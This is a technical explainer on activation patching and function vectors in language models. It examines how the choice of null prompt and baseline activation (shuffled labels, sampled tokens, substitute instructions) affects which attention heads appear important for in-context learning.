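# Null prompts and baseline activations in causal analyses of in-context learning

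## What is compared when a component is called important for in-context learning?

In in-context learning, a language model performs a task specified only by its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave the model a prompt containing worked examples, typically between 10 and 100, followed by one last input to complete. For example, given the prompt "Italy → Rome, Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima, France →", a capable model continues with "Paris". Each completed pair is a demonstration, and "France" is the query.

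The word "capital" appears nowhere in that prompt. The model presumably stored the capital of France during training, along with the country's currency and language, so the demonstrations indicate which relation to use, not the fact itself. (Brown and colleagues left open how much such prompts teach a model something new and how much they help it recognize a pattern from training.) Information about the country-to-capital relation must therefore pass from the demonstrations to the final arrow, where the model produces its answer. Researchers want to know which parts of the model carry this information.

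Attention heads are the obvious candidates. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all these models, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, which every layer updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: it is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything that the layers so far have added. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head reads from the vectors at earlier positions and adds its output to the vector at the current one. The layer's other part, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. At the last token the update for layer ℓ is

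h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + … + a(ℓ,J)

where h is the residual stream, m the output of the feed-forward network and a(ℓ,j) the output of head j. Because the head outputs simply add up, an experimenter can take one of them out of the sum, put another vector in its place and leave the other heads of that layer as they were. Later layers then compute from the altered sum, so the measured effect includes whatever they do in response.

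### Donor and recipient

This replacement is called activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the same model. In the first, the model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its internal activations. In the second, it processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the first run. If the probability of "Paris" rises from the second run to the third, the component carried information that matters for that answer. The clean run here is the donor and the corrupted run is the recipient.

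For in-context learning the informative prompt is the one with good demonstrations, and the experimenter has to supply a counterpart that conveys nothing about the task. Such a counterpart is a null prompt. The commonest one keeps the demonstrations' inputs and outputs but pairs them at random: "Italy → Lima, Japan → Rome, Peru → Tokyo, France →". This is a shuffled-label prompt, and it still shows the model a good deal, such as the arrows and a list of capitals. (Prompting research has also used "null prompt" in another sense: Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, mean by it a template with no added wording, only the input fields and a blank to fill.)

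Patching can only detect a component whose activation differs between donor and recipient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching between this prompt and its Italian translation shows where the model represents the language of the text, while patching between it and "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. In another of their examples, the prompts ask which country Angela Merkel leads and which Joe Biden leads. A component that registers only that the answer must be a country has the same activation in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it.

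The same holds for the capitals prompt. Suppose a head detects that the text alternates between a country and a city. Its output may be nearly identical on the informative and shuffled prompts, in which case patching will give it a score near zero. That score shows only that the head responds similarly to these two prompts. The same head might score highly against a null prompt with no cities in it.

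### Restoring an answer and breaking one

An experimenter can patch in either direction. Inserting an informative activation into a null prompt, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether the component suffices to restore the right answer. Inserting a null activation into an informative prompt, which they call noising, tests whether the model needs the component to keep the answer. The two tests can give completely different results.

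When two heads each carry the full information "country to capital" and a later part of the model needs only one of them, they form an OR gate. Restoring either head in the shuffled prompt brings back "Paris", so denoising finds both. Corrupting either head in the informative prompt leaves the answer intact because the other still supplies the information, so noising finds neither. If the later part needs both heads at once, they form an AND gate. Restoring one head alone then fails to bring back the answer, while corrupting either one removes it. An experiment run in only one direction would therefore miss both heads in one of these two circuits.

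Real models contain OR structures. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on backup heads, which contribute little in a normal run but take over when an experimenter disables another head. In one case, the backup replaced about 70 percent of the lost contribution. A noising test therefore misses part of the original head's importance, though usually not all of it.

A late-layer component's activation in the donor run depends on the outputs of earlier components in that run, so transplanting it also transplants their effects. Transplanting one late head can therefore restore the answer even when the model needed three earlier heads to produce that head's output.

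Two papers state the same caution more formally. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) algebraically compares patching with ablation for a single block. Ablation removes a component's contribution, in this case by editing the weights. Whether patching a component suffices depends on the difference between its activations in the two runs, while whether the model needs the component depends on its activation in the recipient. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a successful patch does not show that the patched components are unique, since other sets might have restored the answer equally well, and endorses running both directions.

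### How Todd and colleagues rank heads

Most later work on this question adopts or modifies a procedure from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). The procedure works in the restoring direction, transplanting the output of one head at a time from informative prompts into shuffled-label prompts. In an example from the paper's poster, the task prompt is "arrive:depart, small:big, common:", which calls for "rare", and the shuffled prompt is "bright:fragile, lost:narrow, fast:", where the target is "slow". Because the two queries differ, the transplanted output has to carry something about antonyms in general, not just the word "rare", to raise the probability of "slow".

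The full procedure replaces the single donor prompt with an average. The steps below are for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers with 16 heads each.

1. Todd and colleagues chose tasks that the model can do in context. They required accuracy with ten demonstrations to beat the score for always giving the most common answer, which left 18 tasks, among them antonyms, translation and country-capital.

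2. For each task t they collected 100 informative prompts with ten demonstrations each, and by the paper's definition a prompt qualifies only if the model ranks the correct answer highest. They recorded the output of every head h at the last token and averaged it over the 100 prompts:

   ā(h,t) = (1/100) × the sum of a(h,p) over the 100 prompts p

   This is the task-conditioned mean. It takes the place of the donor's activation, and it describes runs in which in-context learning succeeded.

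3. For the same task they built 25 shuffled-label prompts, again with ten demonstrations, and recorded the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y in each.

4. They ran each shuffled prompt s again with the output of one head replaced by its task-conditioned mean. The change in probability is the causal indirect effect:

   CIE(h,s) = P(y | s, with a(h) replaced by ā(h,t)) − P(y | s)

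5. They repeated this for every head and averaged, first over the 25 prompts of a task and then over the tasks, to get the average indirect effect:

   AIE(h) = (1/18) × the sum over tasks of [ (1/25) × the sum of CIE(h,s) over that task's shuffled prompts ]

6. They ranked all heads by AIE and kept the top ten. For larger models they kept more, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

7. For each task they added up the task-conditioned means of the chosen heads. The result is the function vector:

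   v(t) = the sum of ā(h,t) over the chosen heads h

GPT-J has 448 heads, so testing each one on 18 tasks with 25 prompts per task takes 201,600 patched runs. Todd and colleagues limited the selection to ten heads because they found that, for most tasks, the benefit of adding more began to level off there. The chosen heads are mostly in the early-middle layers. From the last token, they attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, where one would expect to find information about the task.

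Todd and colleagues then tested the function vector on its own by adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way up the model, as the model processed a zero-shot prompt, here meaning the query in its template with no demonstrations. (Brown and colleagues use "zero-shot" for a prompt that also contains an instruction.) Over six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 percent on queries it could already answer with ten demonstrations. Adding the average of the whole residual stream at that layer, with no selection of heads, raised accuracy only to 9.5 percent. This is good evidence that the selected heads carry something that can make the model perform the task, but weaker evidence that the model depends on those heads in an ordinary run, because every step inserts activations.

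The details of this widely used recipe also affect its results. Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, applied the AIE ranking to prompts with written instructions in three models and compared it with a method that traces the output back through the network in a single backward pass. The two methods selected mostly different heads. When all tasks shared one set of heads, the backward method gave function vectors that were up to 19 percentage points more accurate; when each task had its own set, AIE did about as well. They also returned each head's mean to its original place instead of adding one summed vector at a single layer, which raised accuracy by up to 16 points. A high AIE rank is therefore some evidence that a head can carry the task, but other sets of heads may work too.

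### Two heads, with invented numbers

Suppose a study compares head A with head B on two tasks, using two shuffled prompts for each task. The probabilities below are made up.

| Task and correct answer | Shuffled prompt, no patch | With A's mean inserted | With B's mean inserted | CIE of A | CIE of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital: Paris | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Capital: Nairobi | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
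| Antonym: slow | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Antonym: cold | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Head A averages 0.25 on capitals and 0.15 on antonyms, so its AIE is 0.20. Head B averages 0.02 and 0.32, so its AIE is 0.17 and it ranks below A. If the study keeps only the top head, its function vector for antonyms will be A's mean output on antonym prompts, although B's effect on that task is about twice as large. Averaging over tasks favors heads that help a little on every task. The effect is stronger with 18 tasks, where a head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.36 in one task and does nothing in the other 17 has an AIE of 0.02.

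Changing only the null prompt can change the ranking, even if the model and the vectors inserted for A and B stay the same. Suppose a different way of shuffling makes it easier for the model to guess that it should name a capital, so that "Paris" starts at 0.60 and "Nairobi" at 0.50, and inserting A's mean raises them to 0.70 and 0.60. A's effect on capitals falls to 0.10 and its AIE to 0.125. If B's effects are unchanged, B now ranks first.

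The null prompt has this much influence on the CIE because it enters the calculation twice. The inserted vector's effect depends on the prompt, and the prompt also sets the starting probability that the formula subtracts. If the starting probability is 0.60, no head can score above 0.40. If it is 0.05, no head can score below −0.05, so a head that strongly suppresses the right answer looks almost neutral. Zhang and Nanda raise this second problem as an objection to measuring probability, and prefer the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right answer and for a specific wrong one.

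Patching in the opposite direction could lead to yet another conclusion about A. Suppose the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.92 on the informative prompt, and this falls only to 0.89 when A's output is replaced with its output from a shuffled prompt. A would then seem dispensable, perhaps because other heads carry the same information, but its CIE of 0.30 in the restoring direction would still be correct.

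The experimenter chooses both the null prompt and the baseline activation in these calculations. The null prompt can be a shuffled list, an unrelated instruction or no context at all. Zhang and Nanda found that this kind of choice also matters outside in-context learning. When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right person's name, two ways of corrupting the prompt led them to identify different sets of heads, whichever measure they used. The baseline activation is the vector that replaces a head's own output. Todd and colleagues use a mean over successful prompts for the task. An ablation may use a mean over other text, a vector of zeros or the head's output on a null prompt, and the size of the measured loss depends on this choice.

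## What does shuffling the labels remove, and what does it leave?

Todd and colleagues write each demonstration on two lines, with "Q:" before the input and "A:" before the output. The query comes last, with nothing after its "A:". The simplest way to shuffle the labels is to leave the inputs in place and randomly reorder the outputs, as in this example with ten demonstrations of the country-capital task.

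| Input | Output in the informative prompt | Output in the shuffled prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Rome | Havana |
| Japan | Tokyo | Oslo |
| Peru | Lima | Accra |
| Kenya | Nairobi | Rome |
| Norway | Oslo | Madrid |
| Egypt | Cairo | Cairo |
| Cuba | Havana | Tokyo |
| Iraq | Baghdad | Lima |
| Spain | Madrid | Nairobi |
| Ghana | Accra | Baghdad |
| France (query) | | |

The two prompts contain the same words and are meant to differ only in which output is paired with which input. They share the template, the number of demonstrations, the inputs, the set of outputs, the query and the total length in tokens. "Paris" appears in neither prompt. When outputs differ in token length, shuffling them shifts the positions of the words between them. Todd and colleagues kept only single-token words in their antonym and synonym data, so the positions also match for those tasks.

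Researchers use the name for more than one procedure. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe shuffling the outputs while keeping the inputs. The table above does the same, so "Rome" is still in the prompt, three lines below Italy. The antonym example on the poster by Todd and colleagues, "bright:fragile, lost:narrow", takes its outputs from other antonym pairs. It cannot be a reshuffling of its own two pairs, because neither output is the opposite of either input. This second procedure keeps the kind of output but not the particular words, and the correct output for each input is usually missing from the prompt.

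### Correct pairs that survive by chance

Todd and colleagues define a shuffled prompt as one with no systematic relationship between inputs and outputs. This definition allows some pairs to be correct by chance, such as Egypt and Cairo in a prompt that pairs countries with capitals. Such pairs are common if the experimenter uses a plain random permutation.

With n different outputs, each input has a chance of 1/n of getting its own output back. The expected number of correct pairs is therefore n × 1/n = 1, whether the prompt has three demonstrations or a hundred. The probability that no pair is correct is

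1 − 1 + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ± 1/n!

which quickly approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. For ten demonstrations, roughly 37 percent of shuffled prompts have no correct pair, 37 percent have exactly one, 18 percent have two and 8 percent have three or more. In a batch of 25 prompts for one task, about 16 would contain at least one correct demonstration.

Repeated outputs make this much worse. If label c occurs n(c) times among n demonstrations, the expected number of correct pairs after a permutation is

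the sum over labels of n(c)² / n

Shuffling the labels of ten athletes who play three sports, split 4, 3 and 3, leaves an expected (16 + 9 + 9)/10 = 3.4 correct pairs. For ten film reviews, five positive and five negative, the expected number is 5. If eight of the ten reviews are positive, it is 6.8, and if all ten are, shuffling changes nothing.

In the balanced case, whenever a positive review gets a negative label, some negative review must get a positive one. Errors therefore come in twos, and the number of correct labels is always even, never five. It is four or six with a probability of about 40 percent each, and two or eight with a probability of about 10 percent each. In half of the shuffled prompts, most of the demonstrations are correct, and one prompt in 252 is unchanged.

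For a task with ten different outputs, an experimenter can reject any permutation that leaves a pair intact and draw again, which takes fewer than three tries on average. With two labels, this method produces a prompt that demonstrates a consistent rule, the reverse of the original, because the only arrangement without a correct pair labels every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive". *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses such inverted demonstrations to test whether models can learn a reversed labelling from a prompt. For a two-label prompt to carry no information about the rule, half of the pairs in each class must be correct. With eight demonstrations, four of each class, an experimenter can arrange this exactly by flipping two labels in each class.

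A third option is to sample each label separately from the list of possible labels. With ten demonstrations and two labels, this also leaves five correct pairs on average, but it doesn't preserve the label proportions. Only about a quarter of such prompts have five labels of each kind, and one in 512 has the same label ten times. For a task with many possible outputs, sampling leaves almost no correct pairs. The country-capital data contain 197 pairs, so drawing ten capitals from the whole set would give about 0.05 correct pairs per prompt on average.

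### Guessing the rule from the outputs

A prompt with no correct pairs can still indicate the task. In the shuffled English-French prompt "dog → fromage, cheese → maison, house → chien, bread →", all the inputs are English words and all the outputs are French. A model that predicts another French word after "bread" can produce "pain" without correct pairs. Similarly, the obvious continuation of the shuffled capitalisation prompt "apple → River, river → Stone, stone → Apple, table →" is "Table".

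In these tasks, the model can infer from the outputs what kind of word to produce, and the query, which shuffling doesn't change, determines which word of that kind it picks. This guess is right whenever the rule's answer is also the word of that kind most strongly associated with the query, as is clearly the case for France and Paris.

A model cannot infer the rule from shuffled labels when two plausible rules have the same inputs and outputs. Todd and colleagues include a next-item task, in which "Monday" calls for "Tuesday", and a previous-item task, in which it calls for "Sunday". Shuffled days of the week do not favor either rule. Antonyms and synonyms overlap in the same way, since "fast" could lead to "slow" or to "quick". Shuffling therefore removes the rule fairly thoroughly for some tasks in the collection and only weakly for others, and the AIE averages over both. Todd and colleagues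 acknowledge that models can guess some tasks from wrong labels. In their tests, GPT-J still answered 39 percent of shuffled prompts correctly, averaged over six tasks.

In a separate experiment, they roughly estimated how much the output set alone contributes. They converted each function vector into a ranking of the words it promotes, then built a new vector to promote the same top 100 words by the same amounts. On country-capital queries without demonstrations, the new vector reached 58 percent accuracy, against 83 percent for the original. On antonyms it reached 5 percent against 48. The result for capitalisation, 6 percent against 71, is harder to explain, but perhaps promoting a hundred assorted capitalised words, such as "Vanilla" and "Copy", is not enough to convey the instruction to capitalise.

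Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) hypothesize in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* that a model first infers the answer and then maps it to one of the labels shown in the prompt. This would explain why irrelevant labels often do so little harm. If they are right, shuffling the labels could leave much of the inference step intact when the model has already learned the task in training, because the prompt still contains the inputs and the query.

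### Min and colleagues, and the replies

The best-known evidence on random labels predates this use of them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. They compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with each label drawn at random from the task's label set. On a two-label task, about eight of the 16 random labels were still correct.

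Performance dropped by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. The demonstrations kept at least 92 percent of their benefit in three of the four combinations of model and task type that they examined. The exception was GPT-J on classification, which lost nearly 10 points.

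The set of labels did matter. When the researchers replaced the labels with random English words, accuracy fell by a further 5 to 16 points in models that predict a label from the input. Accuracy barely changed under the "channel" method, which scores how likely the input is given each label, so the model never has to produce a label. Listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, was no better than giving no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and what format to follow, while the correspondence between input and label comes from training.

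If the pairing of inputs with labels contributes 2 or 3 points of accuracy, a prompt that removes only the pairing would be a poor null prompt for a causal analysis.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied within months that the averages hid large differences. They fitted a line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels and used its slope to measure sensitivity. Across 17 classification datasets, the slope was about 0.31 in their main setup, meaning that each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. For individual datasets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. This comparison is harsher than one between correct and random labels, because a prompt with only wrong labels may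 demonstrate a rule of its own.

They also found that the least sensitive tasks were mostly ones where the model barely beat chance, so random labels could not lower its accuracy much. Min and colleagues had similarly noted that several models that predicted labels directly did not clearly beat guessing on many classification datasets, even with correct demonstrations. Calibrating the output probabilities or using the channel method also reduced the sensitivity, and the channel method was prominent in the original results.

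A second measure from Yoo and colleagues is directly useful here:

GLER = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

The ground-truth label effect ratio is the share of the demonstrations' benefit that depends on correct labels. If accuracy is 80 percent with correct labels, 70 with random ones and 40 without demonstrations, the ratio is 0.25. An experiment that contrasts correct with random labels can then account for only a quarter of the benefit. The remaining three quarters come from things that both prompts share.

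Unlike most of the tasks that Min and colleagues tested, function-vector tasks require the model to produce a word that the prompt has not listed. Min and colleagues explicitly left such open-ended tasks to others. Later results suggest that the pairing of inputs with labels matters more in these tasks, at least once a model is capable enough. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) permuted the labels in Todd and colleagues' tasks for small models of three sizes. Accuracy held up at 0.13 billion parameters but dropped at 0.5 and 1 billion, whichever training curriculum the models had followed. The proposed explanation is that the smallest models took only format and likely answers from the demonstrations, while the larger ones had learned to rely on the pairs, so permuting the labels caused errors.

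In audio models, too, the effect of shuffling labels depends on the task. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), two models received spoken examples with labels taken from other clips. They followed the required output format as well as before. Emotion recognition, where the answer is one of a few labels, stayed about the same, but speech transcription clearly got worse. An emotion label from another clip is still a valid answer to the task, while a transcript from another clip is of little use as an example of transcription.

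So whether labels matter depends on the task, the model and how answers are scored. Given the 2022 finding, anyone who uses shuffled prompts should report how well the model does on them for each task, though the finding does not rule out that shuffling removes something.

### Demonstrations with only one label

Shuffling preserves the set of labels, and that set alone can strongly influence a model's answer. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows this in tests of six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The tests used four two-way choices: dog or cat, positive or negative, hot or cold, and big or small. In the main condition, all eight demonstrations in each prompt had the same label, which was always the opposite of the correct answer to the query. A typical prompt described eight animals, each labelled "cat", and then described a dog.

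Accuracy was at most 12 percent in all six models, and zero in four of them. With balanced, correct labels, it was between 51 and 86 percent. Three of the models reached only 51 to 56 percent in that control, about chance for a two-way choice, so the drop is more informative in the larger models. Qwen3-8B, the largest, fell from 86 percent to zero. Its accuracy was still 42 percent when seven of the eight labels were "cat".

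Eight identical labels in a row are decent evidence that the answer is always the same, so a model might reasonably repeat the label. Liu therefore added a condition with varied nonsense labels, drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", which suggest no single answer. In four models, the five nonsense words still received between 42 and 67 percent of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2 percent. Liu interprets this to mean that models treat the words in the label position as the complete list of permitted answers.

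A test with four animals (dog, cat, bird and fish) separates the effect of the label set from the effect of pairing inputs with labels. The figures are the probability of the correct answer.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and correct | 0.327 | 0.563 | 0.820 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.461 | 0.312 |
| Correct answer never appears as a label | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.409 |
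| All the same wrong label ("cat") | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Without demonstrations, the probability was at most 0.002 in all three models. Random labels therefore account for about 69 percent of the final value in Pythia, 82 percent in Llama and 38 percent in Qwen. These shares, calculated by dividing Liu's figures, matter for patching because the CIE is a difference in probability. A contrast between correct and random labels captures less than a third of what the demonstrations add in the two small models, Pythia and Llama, and more than 60 percent in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen.

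The third row also weakens the claim that the demonstrated labels form a closed list. Llama and Qwen still gave "dog" probabilities of 0.35 and 0.41, respectively, when no demonstration used it. In the country-capital task, a capable model regularly answers "Paris" after seeing ten other capitals, so the prompt there seems to convey a category of answers. Liu's result applies most directly to classification with a few fixed labels. The models were small by current standards, and instruction-tuned models gave mixed results with their usual chat formatting.

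The position of a lucky match may also matter. A single correctly labelled demonstration raised accuracy from zero to 100 percent when it came eighth, just before the query, but had no effect when it came first. That demonstration also added a label missing from the prompt, which a lucky match in a shuffled prompt does not do. Still, if a shuffled prompt's ten outputs all differ, it has a one-in-ten chance of ending with a correct pair, and it may then convey more of the task than a prompt that begins with its correct pair. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) recounts earlier work in which rearranging the same demonstrations could move accuracy from near chance to near the best achievable.

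### What a low score against a shuffled prompt can mean

A head's CIE depends on how far its task-conditioned mean differs from its own output in the shuffled prompt s. For small changes,

CIE(h,s) ≈ g · (ā(h,t) − a(h,s))

where g is the direction in which a change to the head's output would most increase the probability of the right answer. A head that registers only the template, or only that the outputs are capital cities, therefore scores near zero, like the earlier example of a head that detects countries alternating with cities. The model may need both kinds of information. If it did not know that it should name a capital, it could answer "euro" or "French", and Liu's results suggest how badly things can go when the labels on show exclude the right answer.

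It is therefore reasonable to expect, by default, that heads carrying the output set or the format will rank low, but this expectation can fail in both directions.

A head may carry information only about the output set, but still depend on the pairing of inputs and outputs to get that information. Suppose it reads from the output positions only when earlier layers have marked an input and output as a matching pair, so that it responds to "Italy → Rome" but not to "Italy → Havana". Its output then differs between the two prompts, and inserting the mean restores the information that the answer is a capital. The head therefore gets a high score, and a researcher could easily mistake it for one that carries the country-to-capital rule.

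The method of shuffling can also affect a head's score. A permutation preserves how often each label occurs, so a head that tracks only these counts gives the same output. If the experimenter samples the labels instead, a balanced prompt of five positive and five negative reviews can become one with eight positive labels. The head's output then changes, and its score may change too, even though the head contains no information about which label belongs to which review.

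A head may also score well because its normal output on the shuffled prompt lowered the probability of the correct answer. Most pairs in a shuffled prompt are false, so the prompt is misleading as well as uninformative. Liu cites earlier work on late-layer heads that copy wrong labels from such demonstrations. In the table at the start of this section, a head of that type might copy "Baghdad" from the last line, leaving "Baghdad" with a probability of, for example, 0.30 and "Paris" with 0.20. The head's mean over many informative prompts favors no particular city, so inserting that mean might cut "Baghdad" to 0.10. If the other words share the freed probability in proportion, "Paris" rises to about 0.26. The head then has a CIE of about 0.06, even though it supplied no information about France or capitals.

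The reverse error is to underrate heads that do carry the rule. When the model can guess the task from the outputs alone, the starting probability is already high, which limits the CIE. A head's low score on translation may therefore reflect the prompts more than the head, and a next-item task would test it more fairly.

A high rank also does not show that a head carries only the rule. The comparison with shuffled prompts selects heads by the difference between two activations, but the function vector adds up their whole task-conditioned means. Because the procedure never subtracts the shuffled activation, the vector keeps any part that was the same in both conditions. This may be why most of the function vectors that Todd and colleagues decoded promoted words from the task's output set.

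Yin and Steinhardt provide some evidence on how often low-scoring heads matter. They scored every head in 12 models against shuffled prompts, with 100 prompts per task, and compared the scores with a measure of induction. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It can copy from a template or a list of labels in this way whether or not the pairs are correct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 percent on both measures, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. In most models, though, the induction heads were still around the 90th to 95th percentile of the shuffled-label ranking.

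Yin and Steinhardt then disabled induction heads while sparing those with the highest shuffled-label scores. In models above 1 billion parameters, accuracy with ten demonstrations dropped no more than when they disabled random heads. For these heads and tasks, a low rank on the shuffled-label score was therefore a fair sign that a head mattered little to accuracy. Their main test replaced each disabled head's output with its average over similar task prompts, which could have preserved a contribution to the common format, but they report similar results with other ways of disabling heads. They also measured how much better the models predicted the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling the same induction heads reduced this improvement more than disabling the heads with high shuffled-label scores did, although the gap narrowed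 as the models grew.

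## How is a null prompt built when there are no labels to shuffle?

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" specifies a task without input-output pairs, so there are no labels to shuffle. Scrambling its words would not help much, because "Capital its country to city a map" still mentions countries and capitals, and a capable model could probably infer the task. The experimenter has to use a different text as the null prompt and decide in which respects it should resemble the instruction.

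In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure of Todd and colleagues to written instructions, which have no labels to shuffle. They built each null prompt by replacing the instruction with an uninformative text and keeping the rest of the template, a query in the usual "Q:" and "A:" format. To get the real instructions, they gave demonstrations of each task to a large model, Llama-3.1-405B, and had it write instructions, some of at most 16 tokens and some longer. For each smaller model under study, they kept the five instructions per task that gave the highest accuracy. They used as many prompts as the original procedure, split evenly among the five instructions.

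### Three substitutes for an instruction

Davidson and colleagues built these texts in three ways. One of the instructions for the country-capital task was "Country to capital city correlation", and they print these substitutes for it:

| Kind of null instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | ields Plug AD Allman |
| Encyclopedia text | Critic Grace Dent has |
| Instruction for another task | English to German dictionary lookup |

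The sampled tokens copy the instruction's probabilities one token at a time.

1. The model under study processes the instruction, and the experimenter records the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it.

2. The null text starts empty, apart from the marker that opens every sequence. At each position, the model assigns a log-probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the null tokens chosen so far. The procedure ignores special tokens that do not stand for text.

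3. The experimenter looks for tokens whose log-probability is within 0.1 of the value recorded for the instruction at that position. If there are none, the tolerance widens to 0.2, then 0.3, and so on until at least one token qualifies.

4. The experimenter picks one of the qualifying tokens at random, with equal chances, and appends it. The process stops when the null text has as many tokens as the instruction.

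With natural logarithms, a tolerance of 0.1 lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of up to about 1.1. If an instruction token had a probability of 0.001, its counterpart's probability would be between roughly 0.0009 and 0.0011.

For the encyclopedia text, Davidson and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the beginnings of randomly drawn entries, ending each at a space, and kept those of up to 64 tokens. They stored about 65,000 of these passages with their total log-probability under each model. For a given instruction, they gathered at least 100 passages with the same number of tokens, allowing a difference of one token, then two, if there were too few. From these, they chose the five whose total log-probability was closest to the instruction's.

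Instructions for other tasks went through the same selection, except that the pool was everything the 405B model had written for the remaining tasks.

Matching the total log-probability is a looser constraint than matching the log-probability of each token. A four-token text with log-probabilities of −6, −6, −6 and −6 has the same total as one with −15, −5, −3 and −1, even though the second text starts with a very surprising token and then becomes predictable.

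### What each substitute controls for

All three substitutes keep the query, the template and, at least roughly, the number of tokens before the answer. They also roughly preserve the probability the model assigns to the text. Sampled tokens control for little else. If a head's output differs between the instruction and "ields Plug AD Allman", the head may be responding to the task, but also to English, grammar or the absence of computer code.

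Encyclopedia text removes most of those alternatives, since a head that responds to fluent English should behave similarly in both conditions. The genre still changes, because a Wikipedia passage describes something rather than making a request. Many of the passages also break off mid-sentence just before the "Q:", as in "Critic Grace Dent has". A passage can also be accidentally relevant to the task. Another substitute for the country-capital instruction is "A major German defensive position", which might nudge a model towards Berlin.

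An instruction for another task has the most in common with the original instruction, since it also requests some operation on the query and uses similar vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues point out that it still conveys that there is a task, so comparing the two instructions may help to locate information about the particular task. Sampled tokens and encyclopedia text do not convey this "task-ness", so comparing an instruction with them may also locate components that respond to the presence of a task in general.

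Suppose one head's output indicates only that the prompt contains an instruction, and another's indicates that the answer should be a capital. If the null text is "English to German dictionary lookup", the first head scores about zero, while the second can still score well. If it is "Critic Grace Dent has", both may score above zero. The separation is imperfect because every null prompt keeps "Q:" and "A:", which by themselves suggest that the model should answer something. Davidson and colleagues averaged each head's effect over all three kinds of null text and both instruction lengths, after finding that the top heads changed little between these conditions. Their final ranking therefore mixes heads that indicate the particular task with heads that indicate only that there is a task.

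A drawback of using another task's instruction is that it points the model to a wrong answer. After "English to German dictionary lookup", the correct response to "Egypt" is "Ägypten", so "Cairo" may start with a lower probability than it would after random tokens. As with the heads that copy wrong labels from shuffled prompts, a patch could then produce a positive CIE just by weakening the German translation.

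The opposite problem arises when the other task is nearly the same. The selection excludes only instructions written for the same task, and 24 of the 50 tasks are in pairs that differ in whether the model chooses from three words or five. An instruction for the three-word version could therefore serve as a null text for the five-word version. In one printed case that comes close to this, the informative instruction is "Select the word that is not a noun", and its supposedly uninformative substitutes include "Find the odd one out among these words". If the other words on the list are nouns, both instructions lead to the same answer, so even a head that the model relies on would score low.

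Demonstrations allow a cleaner version of this contrast. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) relabels every demonstration according to another task's rule. The resulting prompt demonstrates a complete and consistent but wrong rule, and differs from the informative prompt only in its labels. The experiment then inserts activations from the clean run and reports recovery on a scale where 0 is the accuracy with the relabelled prompt and 1 is the accuracy of the clean run.

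### Is probability the right thing to match?

Matching on probability is sensible because very unexpected text may alter a model's activations in many ways unrelated to the task. If the null text is as unexpected as the instruction, unexpectedness can't explain the difference in activations between them. But the sampled tokens are obviously noise. For the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term", one null text reads "cabbage(path_info ===". It seems odd that the model would assign this about the same probability as a plain English request.

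This is probably because short instructions are unlikely openings for a text. Few documents begin with "Create an opposing term", so most of its tokens have low probabilities. Many of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary are available at a low probability, and most of them make no sense in context, so a draw with equal chances will usually pick one that doesn't fit. The next token then follows nonsense, which makes it even less likely to fit.

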